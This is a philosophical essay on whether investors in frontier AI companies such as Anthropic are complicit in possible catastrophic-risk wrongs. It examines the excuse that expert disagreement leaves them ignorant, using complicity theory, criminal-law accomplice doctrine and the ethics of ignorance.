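# Reasonable disagreement about AI risk as an excuse for investors

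## The excuse and the ideas it relies on

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to another agent's wrong. A locksmith who knowingly opens a door for a burglar steals nothing, but he shares the blame. A few companies are using outside money to build AI systems that some researchers, including some who work at those companies, think could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. If building such systems wrongs the people it puts at risk, the investors who fund it may be complicit. The question of who is responsible for that funding reached a far larger audience in November 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion in a public share sale, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*.

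One reply is that nobody knows how likely catastrophe is, because the experts disagree, and that nobody can be complicit in a wrong they do not know about. Spelled out, the reply has four premises and two conclusions:

1. An investor is complicit in a company's wrong only if the investor knows that the company is doing wrong.
2. Whether an AI company does wrong by building frontier systems (the most capable of their day) depends on how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe.
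3. Informed, competent experts reasonably disagree about how likely that is.
4. Where experts reasonably disagree, an investor does not know the answer.
5. So investors do not know that the company is doing wrong.
6. So investors are not complicit.

Nothing here settles whether building frontier AI is wrong. The argument concerns what would follow for the funders if it were.

Premise 4 is easy to leave out because it sounds like common sense, but it is open to challenge. Two surveyors can disagree about whether a house is sound while a buyer who has seen the crack in the wall knows that it isn't. Premise 1 can be challenged too. It is a strict form of the knowledge condition, which requires that a contributor know about the wrong and about their own part in it. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) sets a lower bar: the contributor "knew (or could and should have known)"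 both things. On that wording, showing that investors did not know leaves open whether they should have.

### Two disagreements in one

Premises 2 and 3 run together a factual disagreement and a moral one. The factual question is how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. The moral question is what chance of catastrophe a company may impose on people who have not agreed to it. Write *p* for the probability and *t* for the risk threshold, the highest probability that a company may impose given the expected benefits. Development is wrong if *p* is greater than *t*. Four invented people show how the verdicts can come apart:

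| Person | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Highest chance a company may impose (*t*) | Is development wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10% | 1% | Yes |
| Ben | 0.1% | 1% | No |
| Chloe | 10% | 20% | No |
| Dev | 0.1% | 0.01% | Yes |

Ana and Ben share a moral view, but their factual estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Ana and Chloe agree completely about the facts but disagree morally, so better forecasting would not reduce their disagreement.

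Disagreement about *p* matters only if the estimates fall on both sides of *t*. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, another puts it at 50%, and the right threshold is 1%, development is wrong on either estimate. An investor therefore needs some view about the threshold to get from "the experts disagree" to "I don't know whether this is wrong", and the argument as stated does not include one.

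People also disagree about how to set *t*. A simple rule compares expected gains with expected losses. If success would bring a benefit *B* and catastrophe a loss *C*, development does more harm than good on average when *p* × *C* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *B*, so *t* equals *B* / (*B* + *C*). If the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit, *t* is 1%. Counting all the future generations that extinction would prevent makes *C* much larger and *t* much smaller.

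Others object to the calculation itself, since it lets gains to some people offset a risk to other people. Justin Brown makes this objection in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), writing that securities law obliges the company to warn the people buying its shares, but "Nobody asked everyone else." Lack of consent probably lowers the acceptable level of risk, but it can hardly lower it to zero, because a ban on every risk to people who have not agreed to it would also forbid driving to work.

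The split also matters for blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* illustrates factual ignorance with a pilot who begins take-off without realising that the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. She has an excuse unless she is to blame for not knowing. Its example of moral ignorance is Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose men shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. Suppose that some of them did not know they were doing wrong. The philosopher Gideon Rosen and others hold that this ignorance also excuses them unless they are to blame for it. Many philosophers disagree, arguing that a person who is aware of the features that make an act wrong (here, that it kills innocent people) can be blameworthy without believing that it is wrong.

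An investor who mistakenly thinks catastrophe is very unlikely resembles the pilot. An investor who believes the chance is 10%, and is unsure only whether that is too high, has a far more contested excuse, because that investor already knows about the risk that would make the company's conduct wrong. Both can point to disagreement among experts, but it helps the first much more.

### One loan, four states of mind

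Even if the disagreement is purely factual, the argument still depends on what "know" means in premise 1. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US state criminal laws, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Four versions of one story show the differences. In each, a lender finances an old cargo ship that may be unseaworthy. The owner sends it out with a crew of twenty, it sinks, and the crew drowns. The owner is the principal, the one who does the wrong.

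In the first version, the lender wants the ship to sink, perhaps because an insurance policy on the loan pays more than the borrower would, so the lender acts with purpose.

In the second case, the lender would much prefer the ship to arrive. But the lender has read and believes a survey showing that the hull cannot survive a winter crossing, and lends anyway for the interest. The lender acts with knowledge because they are practically certain that the ship will sink, even though the sinking is not part of their plan.

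The third lender has surveys from two competent surveyors. One surveyor puts the chance of sinking at one in ten, and the other calls the hull sound. The lender reads both, sees that the danger may be real, and pays out the loan without asking for a repair or a third opinion. If one in ten is a substantial risk and nothing justifies running it, the lender is reckless, meaning that they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustified risk.

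The fourth lender looks only at the owner's accounts and never thinks about the hull. This lender is negligent, because a reasonable person would have noticed the risk and asked for a survey.

An investor who points to expert disagreement is in the position of the third lender. The investor has heard that some competent people put the chance of catastrophe high and others put it low. This is a fair answer to a charge of acting knowingly, but it also admits that the investor was aware of the risk, which is one of the two conditions for recklessness. The other condition, that the risk was substantial and unjustified, again depends on both *p* and *t*. So the excuse works in full only if premise 1 is true and nothing short of knowledge makes a contributor complicit.

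One argument for a bar that high is that financiers are only indirectly involved in what their borrowers do, and many worthwhile projects (new drugs, dams, nuclear power stations) carry risks that experts dispute. If awareness of a disputed risk were enough for complicity, hardly anyone could fund them. A defender of the excuse can add that an investor who has sincerely and carefully concluded that the low estimates are correct does not believe there is a substantial risk, and so is not disregarding one.

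Blame does not seem to require knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) retells Rosen's example of Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. Dorfman correctly believes that the powder is arsenic, but he does not know it, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist. Nobody would blame him less for that. Partly because of such cases, philosophers who write about blame tend to discuss beliefs and credences (degrees of confidence) rather than knowledge. Alexander Guerrero goes further, arguing that a person who eats meat while knowing that they do not know whether the animal has significant moral status is blameworthy for that alone. If the same principle applies to investors, "nobody knows" is not a defence. But the principle is demanding, and few people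 live by it.

### Excuses and justifications

A justification is a reason why an act was not wrong, while an excuse is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of "excuse" to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. If the owner sent out a leaking ship because the port was under bombardment and staying meant certain death, the owner has a justification. If a competent surveyor had passed the hull and the ship sank from a flaw no survey could find, the lender has an excuse.

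AI companies mostly offer justifications. According to Direct Message News, Anthropic holds that the risks are real and avoidable, and that the right response is to build carefully. If that is correct, the company does no wrong and its investors are not complicit in any. The argument from disagreement matters only if such a justification fails. Investors may well combine the two, saying that "the benefits are enormous, and anyway nobody knows the odds". They can offer the second argument as a fallback in case the first fails. But claiming that the benefits outweigh the risk means taking a view about how large the risk is, and a person who has taken that view cannot easily claim to have no view.

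An excused act is also still wrong. The drowned crew's families still have a complaint against the owner, and a lender who learns the truth afterwards has good reason not to finance the sister ship. A clean survey excuses the lender only until a worse one arrives, so an investor's excuse in one funding round may not last until the next.

### Who the investors are and what they can see

"Nobody knows" treats all investors alike, although they have very different access to the facts.

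Venture funds and other private investors buy shares before a company is listed. Anthropic raised $30 billion this way in February 2026, in a round led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment manager Coatue, according to Hills in the news site Villpress. These investors can bargain for information. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies typically grant information rights only to "Major Investors", those with large holdings, and some investors secure a catch-all right to ask about the company's business and prospects. The NVCA (2020), the trade association of US venture capital, publishes a model letter that entitles an investor without a board seat to consult with and advise management on significant business issues. These rights usually end when the company goes public, according to another law firm, Nixon Peabody. These are standard terms, and a sought-after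 AI company may concede less.

Among investors, large technology companies see the most of what AI developers do. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, covers Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic, using documents that the companies submitted up to September 2024. It describes investors with access to model specifications and development methods. At least one partnership gave the investor advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the partners place engineers in each other's teams. One investor followed weekly revenue trends. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said that it would keep receiving information and that regular meetings with stakeholders would cover safety and security.

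Extensive access to a company's information does not give an investor a vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the public offering, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Nor does such access mean that these companies know how likely catastrophe is. Revenue figures do not help them estimate that, and model specifications may not help much.

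Lenders often finance a building or a batch of chips and have little direct contact with the AI company's research. The credit investor Eagle Point lent about $1.3 billion towards a Texas data centre with Anthropic as its anchor tenant. The loan was part of a $16 billion package in which Google backed the senior debt (Dina, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, 2026). In a larger deal, a separate company set up for the purpose will own the equipment and lease it to Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic*, 2026). Lenders in such deals may rely on credit ratings, which can be based on limited information. The agency KBRA used selected company data to rate Anthropic, according to a Financial Times story relayed by EconoTimes (*FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating*, 2026).

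Buyers at a public offering get a prospectus, the legal document that describes the company and its risks. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic's registration statement had more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. An ordinary buyer can read every page but has no right to ask management further questions.

Holders of index funds may not know that they are investors in AI. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, a list of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December 2026, and funds that track the index "will have to buy" its shares, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*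 (2026). Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, notes that Americans will also come to hold the company through 401(k) workplace retirement plans. A saver who chose such a fund in 2015 made no decision about Anthropic. The saver's money does not go to the company either, because a fund that buys shares on the exchange pays the seller.

Some investors belong to several groups. Google owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it with computing and backs some of its data-centre debt. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers it financing and, Zinner reports, bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Companies this close to Anthropic need more support for saying "nobody knows" than a saver with a retirement account does.

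### Which evidence tests which premise

Philosophical work on complicity and ignorance tests premise 1, that only a knowing contributor is complicit, as do court cases about financiers in which judges had to decide how much a lender must have known. Expert surveys test premise 3 by measuring how far apart the estimates lie, and the reasons experts give help to show whether their disagreement is reasonable. Premise 4, the step from divided experts to an ignorant investor, can be tested against the theory of disagreement, which covers what a layperson should believe when experts disagree, and against some court cases on divided expert opinion. Laboratory experiments bear on the first conclusion, that investors do not know, by testing whether people who profit from a doubt really hold it or just find it convenient. The record of what AI investors were told tests that conclusion for the investors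 themselves. Surveys of experts can inform the probability in premise 2 but cannot set the threshold.

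## Must an accomplice know that the principal is doing wrong?

The first premise of the excuse is that an investor is complicit only if the investor knows that the company is doing wrong. Lepora and Goodin set a lower bar, and they make it part of a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves. An online summary of their book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, has the formula in symbols. In words it is:

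blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how wrong the principal's act is. Contribution is how much the accomplice's help mattered, which depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong and whether the accomplice could have undone the help. Shared purpose is how far the accomplice has the same wrongful aims as the principal. Responsibility requires that the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that their own act would contribute, and knew that the principal's act was wrong, where "knew" includes "could and should have known". If any of these conditions fails, responsibility is zero, and so is the blame, because responsibility multiplies everything else. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame for it.

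Suppose that a company does something with a badness of 100, that an investor's contribution is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the investor shares no wrongful purpose. If the investor is fully responsible, the blame is (1 × 100 × 0.02) + (1 × 0) = 2. If the investor is not responsible at all, it is 0. The units are arbitrary, but they allow comparisons. A fully responsible investor who contributed twice as much would have a blame of 4.

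Shared purpose scores zero because Lepora and Goodin have in mind people who approve of the wrongdoing, and most investors presumably think there is no wrongdoing to approve of. Someone could still dispute the zero. Neither investors nor the companies want a catastrophe, but both want powerful AI systems built and want to make money from them. If building the systems is the wrong, that common aim might count. Setting shared purpose at 5 would raise the investor's blame from 2 to 7, because a small contribution does not shrink the part of the formula that contains shared purpose.

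In the formula, how bad an act is does not depend on who is to blame for it. In one of their examples, Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acts under duress. So a company's excuse does not automatically excuse its investors. If the founders sincerely and reasonably believed that their systems were safe, they might escape blame for imposing an unjustified risk, while an investor who had seen evidence to the contrary might not.

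### What an accomplice could and should have known

In Lepora and Goodin's wording, "could" covers everything the person was able to find out, and "should" narrows this to what was worth the time and effort of finding out. "Could" comes first because nobody has a duty to know what they could not have known. In another chapter, Lepora and Goodin state the same condition as "knowledge or culpable ignorance".

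The excuse is strongest if the test is what an investor could have known. An investor can argue that no amount of reading would have revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because even the best-informed people don't know. If that is the fact that matters, the investor bears no responsibility, however lazy their research was. But an investor could have found out other things, such as how likely the company's own executives and researchers think it is that their work will cause a catastrophe, and what reasons the more worried ones give. Whether these facts matter depends on what the company is supposed to be doing wrong.

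What an investor "could" know also depends on their access to the company, so the same ignorance may excuse a small shareholder but not a cloud provider. The condition about contribution works the same way, and savers who don't realise that they hold AI shares may not meet it. The word "should" in the formula covers how much each of them ought to inquire, but doesn't settle it.

### Partial belief

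When experts disagree, people usually still have some view, such as that the company may well be doing wrong or that it probably isn't. For an investor who is 30% confident that the company is doing wrong, the current formula would give either 2 or 0, depending on whether the investor could and should have known the truth.

One could instead set responsibility equal to the investor's confidence that the principal is doing wrong, which makes the blame 0.3 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.6. This extends Lepora and Goodin's view. They leave room for degrees of responsibility, and elsewhere call complicity "a graded moral notion", but they do not grade it by the accomplice's confidence.

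Grading avoids a sudden jump at the threshold for knowledge. Suppose knowledge takes 95% confidence. Without grading, an investor who is 94% sure, and could not have learned more, gets 0, while one who is 96% sure gets 2. It is hard to believe that they differ that much.

One fault of the simple version is that it rewards people for not thinking. An investor who has never considered the matter has no confidence that the company is doing wrong, and so gets no blame. It would be better to use the confidence the investor would have had after a reasonable inquiry, which brings back the "should have known" standard. If a careless investor is 5% confident, but easily available evidence would have supported 50%, the blame is 1 instead of 0.1.

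A straight line is also too lenient when the stakes are high. If a nurse is 30% confident that a syringe contains a fatal dose and gives the injection without checking the label, nobody would take 70% off the blame. When the harm is grave and checking is easy, a modest suspicion seems to bring most of the blame that certainty would, so a curve that rises steeply and then flattens would fit better. If 30% confidence makes the investor 0.9 responsible, the blame is 1.8, nearly the full amount. On any version of grading, being unsure reduces the investor's blame but does not remove it.

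### Intention, agency and causation

Some philosophers think complicity depends mainly on something other than knowledge, and their accounts might give the strict premise more support. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that what accomplices have in common is a state of mind directed at both their own conduct and the principal's, and that they need not make any difference to what happens. He discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard men at a party planning to rob a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. The burglary was over by the time he arrived. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had come earlier, he would have been an accomplice even if his watching changed nothing.

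Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that Kutz's earlier book bases complicity on "participatory intentions", meaning intentions to do one's part in something that a group does together. This condition is demanding, but it requires only an intention to take part, not knowledge of the wrong. In one of Kutz's examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz counts the engineer as complicit for continuing to work with the company, even though the engineer has only grounds for suspicion.

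An investor who advises the management of an AI company and helps it grow probably has the intention that Kutz requires, but someone who buys its bonds may not. Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz for failing to distinguish participating from contributing. If you give money to a Boy Scout at your door, you contribute to the troop's project without joining the troop. They think that knowingly contributing from outside is enough for complicity, so investors would find it harder to avoid complicity on their account than on Kutz's.

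Pauer-Studer worries instead that people who face blame are good at redescribing what they meant to do. An investor can sincerely say that they only allocate capital. Pauer-Studer would ask whether that description makes sense given the aims and rules of the investor's organisation. It would be an odd description for a fund whose whole business is helping AI companies build larger models.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, describes two ways to become liable for what someone else does. One is to cause it. Suppose I want an enemy dead. I could ask a friend who I think has a 60% chance of agreeing to kill him, or build a machine that works 60% of the time. If the enemy dies, Bazargan-Forward thinks I am liable on the same basis in both cases, because I culpably did something that caused the death. On this account, a person who supplies a gun for a robbery is liable for culpably risking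 the robbery, and need not be sure that it will happen.

The other way is to make someone your agent. A villain asks criminals for money to hire a hitman, and hundreds of small donations bring in far more than the job costs. No single donation makes a difference, but Bazargan-Forward holds every donor liable, because each accepted the villain's implied promise to use the money for a killing. If you make someone your agent, you become liable for what they foreseeably do in pursuit of the agreed aim, even if you didn't want it. If you ask a friend to clean your yard and they recklessly damage the neighbour's orchids, you owe the neighbour something. The agency relation is stronger when the stakes are high and the agreement is formal.

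A funding round scores highly on both, since it involves large sums and contracts drafted by lawyers. But the donors knew that they were paying for a murder, whereas AI investors pay for research and products. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether making someone your agent also makes you complicit in wrongs that you recklessly failed to guard against.

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) disagrees with Kutz about cases like Larkin's. He holds that every accomplice causally contributes to the principal's wrong, and that a failed attempt to help is only an attempt. He sets aside "tricky issues of intention and knowledge." Replying to Michael Moore in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2008) allows that accomplices and principals may differ in their states of mind, but does not pursue the point. So he neither supports the strict premise nor argues against it.

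### Why criminal law asks for more

The premise has better support in criminal law. As Kutz described the rules in 2007, most American courts require an accomplice to intend that the crime succeed, while in England it is enough to know that one's act will tend to help. Neither rule covers someone who merely suspects. The Berkeley law professor Sanford Kadish argues in *Reckless Complicity* (1997) that people who cause harm directly can be guilty without intending it. A driver who recklessly kills a pedestrian, for example, commits manslaughter. Kadish asks why someone who recklessly helps another person do the same harm should go free.

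He finds three considerations behind the rule. One is equal culpability, the idea that an accomplice should be as much at fault as the crime requires the principal to be. He imagines a sick employee who needs papers from his employer's safe and sends a man he knows is a career burglar to get them, giving him the combination. The burglar later comes back for the cash. The employee took a foolish risk, but he did not intend a theft, and burglary requires intent.

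The rule also protects lawful activity. If suspicion were enough to make someone an accomplice, landlords, taxi drivers and barmen would have to worry about what their customers might do. The rule also expresses an individualist ethic, on which people are responsible for their own actions and I share that responsibility only if I deliberately help them.

Kadish thinks that equal culpability is no obstacle if reckless complicity applies only to crimes that a person can commit recklessly. Under that limit, the employee is not guilty of burglary. But suppose that a father lends his car to a son who he knows can barely drive and takes wild risks, and the son goes joyriding and kills someone. Manslaughter requires only recklessness, and the father was reckless, so he can be an accomplice to it. The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams had objected to a similar example, arguing that the father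 was reckless about looking after the keys, while the offence concerns reckless driving. Kadish answers that the risk the father ignored was the risk of reckless driving. He thinks the father may deserve a lighter sentence but is still guilty.

Kadish also does not think that the burden on lawful activity is decisive. The law already punishes people who recklessly cause harm, and this has not stopped ordinary activity. Under the Model Penal Code, ignoring a risk is reckless only if it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, so a taxi driver with a vague suspicion about a passenger is in no danger of liability. Kadish would also require the help to be substantial, to spare people whose part was trivial, such as someone who washes a glass for a guest who later drives home drunk.

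Kadish regards the remaining explanation, individualism, as the real reason for the rule and also as "normatively problematic". He gives the example of a driver who crosses a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, skids, and kills someone. The death depended on a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker standing in the wrong place, and none of this makes the driver seem less guilty. People do feel that the guilt is less when another person's choice intervenes, and Kadish can find no rational defence of the difference. He still does not want legislatures to act on his argument, because he thinks America already punishes too much.

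Protecting lawful activity deserves more weight than Kutz gives it when the help is money. As he points out, almost any act can count as assistance, so the main limit on liability is the requirement about the accomplice's state of mind. He cites Andrew Simester, who resists extending liability to reckless helpers for this reason. Money can help with anything, so if suspecting wrongdoing were enough for liability, a chatbot subscriber would be an accomplice along with the venture capitalists.

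Hurd and Moore (2016), in *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices*, would apply the same mental requirements to accomplices as to principals, and protect ordinary suppliers through a separate defence, which they call a "shopkeeper's privilege". Such a defence might cover a bank that processes an AI company's payroll. A fund that picked out the company and negotiated terms with it would have a weaker claim. The worry about ordinary suppliers is also less pressing for moral blame than for prison. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, the chatbot subscriber's blame is close to zero, and assigning it doesn't require a trial.

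### Knowing of a harm and knowing of a risk

The father in Kadish's example knows there is a serious risk that his son will crash. That is enough to make him reckless, even though he does not know that a crash will happen.

The same holds for a company whose wrong, if it does one, is to expose everyone to an unjustified risk. The company does wrong by imposing the risk, whether or not a catastrophe follows. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, and so has the friend who lent the car. Most drunk journeys end without a crash, and the friend may have been right to expect that this one would too. But the friend knew the driver was drunk, so not knowing there would be a crash is no excuse.

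So an investor can know what makes the company's conduct wrong without knowing that AI will cause a catastrophe. Knowing that the risk is substantial is enough. This weakens the argument that no amount of research could have revealed the truth. Nobody could have found out whether the catastrophe will happen, but investors could have found out that many competent people think the risk is serious.

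Even when experts disagree, an investor's own estimate of the risk can be substantial. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that the pessimists are right and the odds of catastrophe are one in ten, and a 70% chance that there is no danger. The investor should then estimate the risk at 0.3 × 10%, or 3%. If this investor says "I don't know which experts to believe," they are in effect reporting a 3% risk. An investor who gives the pessimists only a 1% chance of being right should estimate the risk at 0.1%, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each group deserves.

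A defender of the excuse might say that the company does wrong only if the true chance of catastrophe is high, and that nobody knows the true chance. But it is much less clear what the true chance of an AI catastrophe would be than it is for a roulette wheel, because nobody can repeat the century many times and count the catastrophes. The only clear candidate may be the chance that the available evidence supports. If that is the chance that matters, the experts' disagreement is part of the evidence, and investors can know about it.

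American accomplice law already contains something similar. According to H2O's *Mens Rea*, part of a free online casebook, an accomplice generally must intend the principal's actions, but for the results needs only the degree of fault that would convict a principal. Kadish gives the example of a pistol coach who chooses a practice area she knows is dangerously close to a footpath. One of her students, who also knows the danger, accidentally shoots a passer-by. If the student is guilty of manslaughter, so is the coach, because she deliberately helped with the dangerous act.

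Funding an AI company is lawful, so the parallel is only moral, but an investor in a funding round is more like the coach than the father. The father hoped that his son would drive to the petrol station and back, whereas the investor wants the company to train more powerful models and can be almost certain that it will, since that is what the money is for. If training them is the reckless act, the investor intended that act, so the charge against this investor does not depend on Kadish's more controversial proposal about people who recklessly help. A lender who finances the company's office building, and would be just as happy if the company sold insurance there, is more like the father.

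If the wrong consists in imposing a risk, the graded version of the formula should use the investor's confidence that imposing this risk is wrong. Suppose the company's act has a badness of 100 because it creates a one-in-ten chance of a harm with a badness of 1,000. The 100 already includes the uncertainty about whether the harm will happen. Multiplying again by the investor's 10% confidence in a catastrophe would count that uncertainty twice and reduce the blame from 2 to 0.2.

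### Doubts about whether the risk is unjustified

This may give the investor an excuse, because someone can know that a risk is substantial and still doubt that it is wrong to run it. Surgeons, for example, knowingly impose substantial risks that they believe are justified. In the kind of case where Kadish thinks it would be safe to hold someone liable, the defendant knows that the risk is both substantial and unjustifiable. An investor might put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and yet think that the medical and economic benefits could justify the risk, or that a careful company lowers the total danger by drawing customers and talent away from careless ones.

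This seems to me the best reply in defense of the excuse, but its strength depends on the size of the risk. If we simply weigh expected gains against expected losses, the benefits of success must be at least 1/32 as large as the loss to justify a 3% chance of catastrophe, 1/9 as large at 10%, and 1/4 at 20%. An investor who accepts the 10% figure can therefore doubt that the risk is unjustified only if they take seriously the idea that the benefits would be at least 1/9 as large as the loss. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that is a lot to believe, though someone who expects AI to end most disease and gives no weight to future generations might believe it. The benefits would have to be larger still because the people put at risk have not consented.

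The doubt must also have played some part in the investor's decision. Gardner considers an arms dealer who says "If I don't do it, somebody else will." Gardner says that even if this is true, the dealer has to justify his own deals, and he can appeal to the deals he prevented only if he went into the trade to prevent them. By the same test, an investor who backed a careful company because it was careful can cite that as a justification, but one who backed it for the returns and heard the safety argument afterwards cannot. Gardner is writing about justifications, and a reasonable doubt would only be an excuse, but it is hard to see how a doubt that never crossed the investor's mind could excuse the investment.

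An investor who sincerely doubts that a company is doing wrong may still be mistaken. If the investor has the facts right and is wrong only about how much risk a company may impose on other people, the mistake is moral, and moral ignorance is a more contested excuse than factual ignorance. Criminal law often does not excuse errors of judgement. Kadish quotes Justice Holmes's remark that a person's fate often depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree, with the jury deciding afterwards what the right estimate was.

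## When ignorance excuses and when it does not

People who do harm without knowing it usually have an excuse, unless their ignorance is their own fault. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and a cyclist dies, nobody should blame the driver. If the brakes had squealed for six months and the driver ignored the noise, the driver can be blamed. The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think this rule covers every kind of ignorance, including ignorance of right and wrong, so a person who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, calls this the Ignorance Thesis.

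This rule is very generous to investors, but it excuses them only if they acted from ignorance, meaning that they would have acted differently if they had known. An investor who would have bought the shares anyway was ignorant, but the ignorance made no difference, so it does not excuse the purchase.

### Following the blame back

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a surprising consequence of the thesis with the example of John, who has a new job at a gym. John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. John didn't know what the button did, so he is to blame for the injury only if he is to blame for not knowing. People can't choose their beliefs at will, so any fault must lie in something John did earlier, such as throwing away the instruction booklet or walking past the warning sign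 without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later.

But throwing away a booklet is an act too, so the same rule applies. If John didn't realise that he ought to read the booklet, he is to blame for throwing it away only if he is to blame for not realising. Whether he is to blame for that depends on some still earlier act, and so on. The chain can end only at an act that John knew was wrong, all things considered, when he did it. Rosen concludes that all blame starts with such acts. They seem to be rare, and outsiders can hardly ever tell whether one occurred, so Rosen and Zimmerman think that a great many ordinary judgements of blame have no basis.

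An imaginary investor, Irene, manages a venture fund. She reads several essays by researchers who think that fears about AI are science fiction, finds them convincing, and puts $20 million into an AI company. The essays are wrong, and the company's work is seriously dangerous. Irene thought that she was doing nothing wrong, so she is to blame only if she is to blame for thinking so. A colleague had sent her a long reply to the sceptics, but she never opened it. She expected it to waste her evening because the sceptics had called its author a crank. She trusted them about that because they had good jobs and two friends she respects had recommended them. Irene never thought "I ought to look into this, and I won't", so by Rosen's standard she is blameless. She would be to blame if she had left the reply unopened for fear of being persuaded to give up a good deal, and had known that this was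 wrong.

Most philosophers think this argument goes wrong, but they disagree about where. William FitzPatrick denies that the chain has to end in knowing wrongdoing. He describes a powerful businessman, Mr. Potter, who thinks his ruthless methods are merely aggressive. If Mr. Potter remains ignorant because he is arrogant, lazy, dismissive or incurious, and we could reasonably expect better from him given his abilities and opportunities, FitzPatrick would blame him directly for his ignorance. Irene's case would then depend on why she believed what the sceptics said about their critics. Neil Levy objects that it is unfair to expect Mr. Potter to correct his arrogance, because he doesn't see it as a fault and so, from his own point of view, has no reason to correct it.

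Others accept that blame requires some awareness of wrongdoing but deny that the awareness must be conscious. The encyclopedia gives the case of Susan, whose libertarian friends tell her she has no duty to pay taxes. She doesn't find their arguments very convincing, but she badly wants to fit in, so she tells herself she needn't pay. Unconsciously, she still believes she should. W. K. Clifford's shipowner, who talks himself into trusting a leaky ship, could easily be in Susan's position, and so could an investor whose friends all work in AI.

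FitzPatrick's answer is closer to how people blame one another, and it seems more believable than the conclusion that hardly anyone is to blame. Its drawback, as Levy points out, is that it blames people for faults they can't see in themselves. But even if Rosen and Zimmerman are right, their view doesn't excuse an investor who pleads expert disagreement. Irene's excuse depends on her being convinced that the company is doing no wrong, and an investor who says that nobody knows is not convinced of that.

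### Knowing that you do not know

Guerrero distinguishes three ways to be ignorant of something. You may never have thought about it, like a saver who has no idea that their pension fund holds AI shares. You may have thought about it and reached a false answer, like Irene. Or you may have thought about it and still not know what to believe. Going ahead involves "taking a chance", as Guerrero puts it, only in the last case.

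Guerrero's counterexample to the Ignorance Thesis is a man called Douglas, who is thinking of killing a pig for dinner. Douglas makes a reasonable effort to find out whether pigs matter morally in a way that would make this wrong, but he still doesn't know. If he knew that the pig mattered in that way, he would leave it alone. He has plenty of other food that he would enjoy, but he likes pork, so he kills the pig. If pigs do matter in that way, Douglas acted from ignorance, and he isn't to blame for his ignorance, because the question is hard and he tried to answer it. Guerrero thinks he is still to blame for killing the pig. If that's right, the Ignorance Thesis is false.

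From this Guerrero develops a principle he calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill". Someone who knows that they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless they believe that something of substantial moral significance compels them to. He thinks parallel principles are plausible for other acts, such as shooting into a place where, for all you know, somebody is standing, or invading a country when you don't know whether the invasion will do more harm than good. The parallel principle for an investor would be that someone who knows that they don't know whether a company is doing a grave wrong is to blame for funding it, unless they have a moral reason of the same weight.

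So "experts disagree" is an odd defence, because anyone who offers it is in effect admitting to being in Douglas's position. It doesn't fit Rosen's own rule either. In a more careful version, which Guerrero quotes from a footnote, Rosen excuses people who would have done nothing blameworthy if the situation had been as they took it to be, as long as they are not to blame for taking it that way. This excuses Irene if she is not to blame for believing the sceptics, because her investment would have been fine if AI had been as harmless as she thought. But the rule gives no result for an investor who thought that AI might be harmless and might be lethal, because that investor did not take things to be any one way.

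Rosen could restrict his thesis to people who don't know that they are ignorant. Guerrero thinks this restricted thesis may well be true but would excuse far fewer people.

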